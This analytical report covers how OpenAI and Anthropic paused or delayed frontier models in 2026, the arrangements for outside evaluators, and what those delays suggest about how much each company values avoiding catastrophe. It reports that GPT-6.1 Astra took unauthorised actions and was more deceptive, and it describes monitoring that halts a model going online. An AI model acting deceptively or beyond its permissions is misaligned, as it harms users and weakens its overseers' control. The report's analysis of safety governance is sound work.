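OpenAI changed its plans several times between August and November 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, gave two reasons for concern, the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training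 by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for the release but didn't rule it out. Constantin reports that the company's new monitoring required about 20 percent more computing power. This is one of the few published figures for what a developer devotes to reducing catastrophic risk, though monitoring also catches ordinary faults.

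OpenAI then held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, also reported that the model was more deceptive. OpenAI had planned to release it in October and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it probably lost weeks of sales of a better model. It has given no figure for the loss.

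Jain's explanation is consistent with a risk limit, since OpenAI had a standard and the model fell below it. But OpenAI didn't publish the standard or connect it to the probability of a catastrophe. Businesses might also stop paying for a model that ignored the limits of its task, for example by deleting their files or contacting their customers without permission. OpenAI could therefore have made the same decision by considering only its own losses. Political pressure may also have mattered, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the following day.

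On the day it confirmed the delay, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and thought it would be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, gives more detail on the company's precautions during research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models without internet access. Monitoring automatically stops the work if a model gets online anyway, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. These measures address the harm a model might do before anyone has decided whether to release it.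 The earlier assumption that holding a model back causes society no loss is more realistic when a developer takes them, but software that is already attacking another system can do a lot in 35 seconds.

### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. ABC News reports that the company moved the start from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

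Reports differ on how much Anthropic stopped. The Associated Press story published by ABC News covers the delay in training but doesn't mention a pause in releases. CNN reported that Anthropic had also stopped the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

A developer that pauses releases loses sales immediately, while one that delays training postpones a model that customers would not have had for months anyway. In his essay, Amodei calls Anthropic's measures voluntary, unilateral "first steps" towards the legislation he wants.

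Amodei described six weeks as a substantial delay, since American companies are close together and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent that day. Nobody can tell from this whether investors thought the delay would cost the company little, valued its caution or were reacting to other news.

Anthropic also didn't explain in the announcement why it chose six weeks. At the rate in Gan's main calibration, six weeks of safety research would cut the danger of losing control by about 28 percent, but only if Anthropic moved all its computing power to that research, which it hasn't said it would do.

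### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Outsiders can check some of these decisions from inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

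After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR researchers estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News. They believed that help from AI explained much of the increase. The published estimate bears directly on Anthropic's fourth threshold. Anthropic's competitors and critics would want to know it, and outsiders could not have made it from public information alone.

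Anthropic's policy also requires the company to arrange a separate review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model past the fourth threshold and the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. They receive an almost complete version within a week of the board seeing it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can criticise the company's reasoning and its redactions.

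None of these arrangements gives an evaluator the power to stop a release. Anthropic doesn't have to wait for the reviewers' comments before releasing a model, and it publishes Risk Reports on a schedule, not before each release. An evaluator who found a serious danger could warn the public within the limits of the agreement, and the company would then have to defend its decision. That is more than DuPont's neighbours had in 1984, but it depends on the company continuing to give evaluators access.

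### Whether these decisions reveal a price

Economists often infer what people think something is worth from what they give up for it. If a developer pays a cost C to reduce the probability of a catastrophe by d, and thinks this worthwhile, it must value avoiding the catastrophe at no less than

C / d.

Applying this to the training delay requires a guess about its cost. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the new model would raise revenue by 10 percent, and the delay only postpones that increase by six weeks, the delay costs about $780 million in revenue. A developer that counted the full $10,000 billion loss in the worked example would accept this cost if the delay reduced the probability of catastrophe by at least 1 in 13,000, while one that counted only its own $150 billion would need a reduction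 of at least about 1 in 190.

Anthropic hasn't published its estimate of d, so the delay is compatible with either price. The cost of the delay is also uncertain. In his essay, Amodei writes that recruits choose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and he encourages them to tell the companies they turned down why. If caution attracts good researchers, customers and investors, a delay may cost the company very little or even make it money.

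There is still some evidence that the companies give real weight to catastrophic risk. OpenAI gave up the chance to sell a finished model and paused its largest planned training run. Anthropic delayed a training run while competitors were close behind. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus in October that Anthropic would not slow down alone, but a month later it did. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. These decisions would be hard to explain if developers cared only about what a court could make them pay.

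The companies chose when to act, how much to give up and how to judge the result, and they can change their minds. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. Some changes made it stricter, such as letting the trust request outside reviews, but the February rewrite removed the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic is therefore trying to build the ability that triggers its fourth threshold.

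A developer that charged itself for expected harm would also respond similarly to similar risks, whether or not anyone was watching, and would restrict a model more as the risk increased. The published decisions are too few and too vague to test whether either company does this. They support only the weaker conclusion that both will sometimes accept delays of weeks or months for safety. None shows what either company would do if safety required it to give up its market position.

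Both companies want governments to make some of these restraints compulsory, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared standards as a starting point. Until governments act, Anthropic's decision in January will be better evidence of how it handles these risks than its announcement in November. If its safety work is behind schedule, extending the delay will hurt its competitive position more than the first six weeks did, because competitors will have had longer to catch up.
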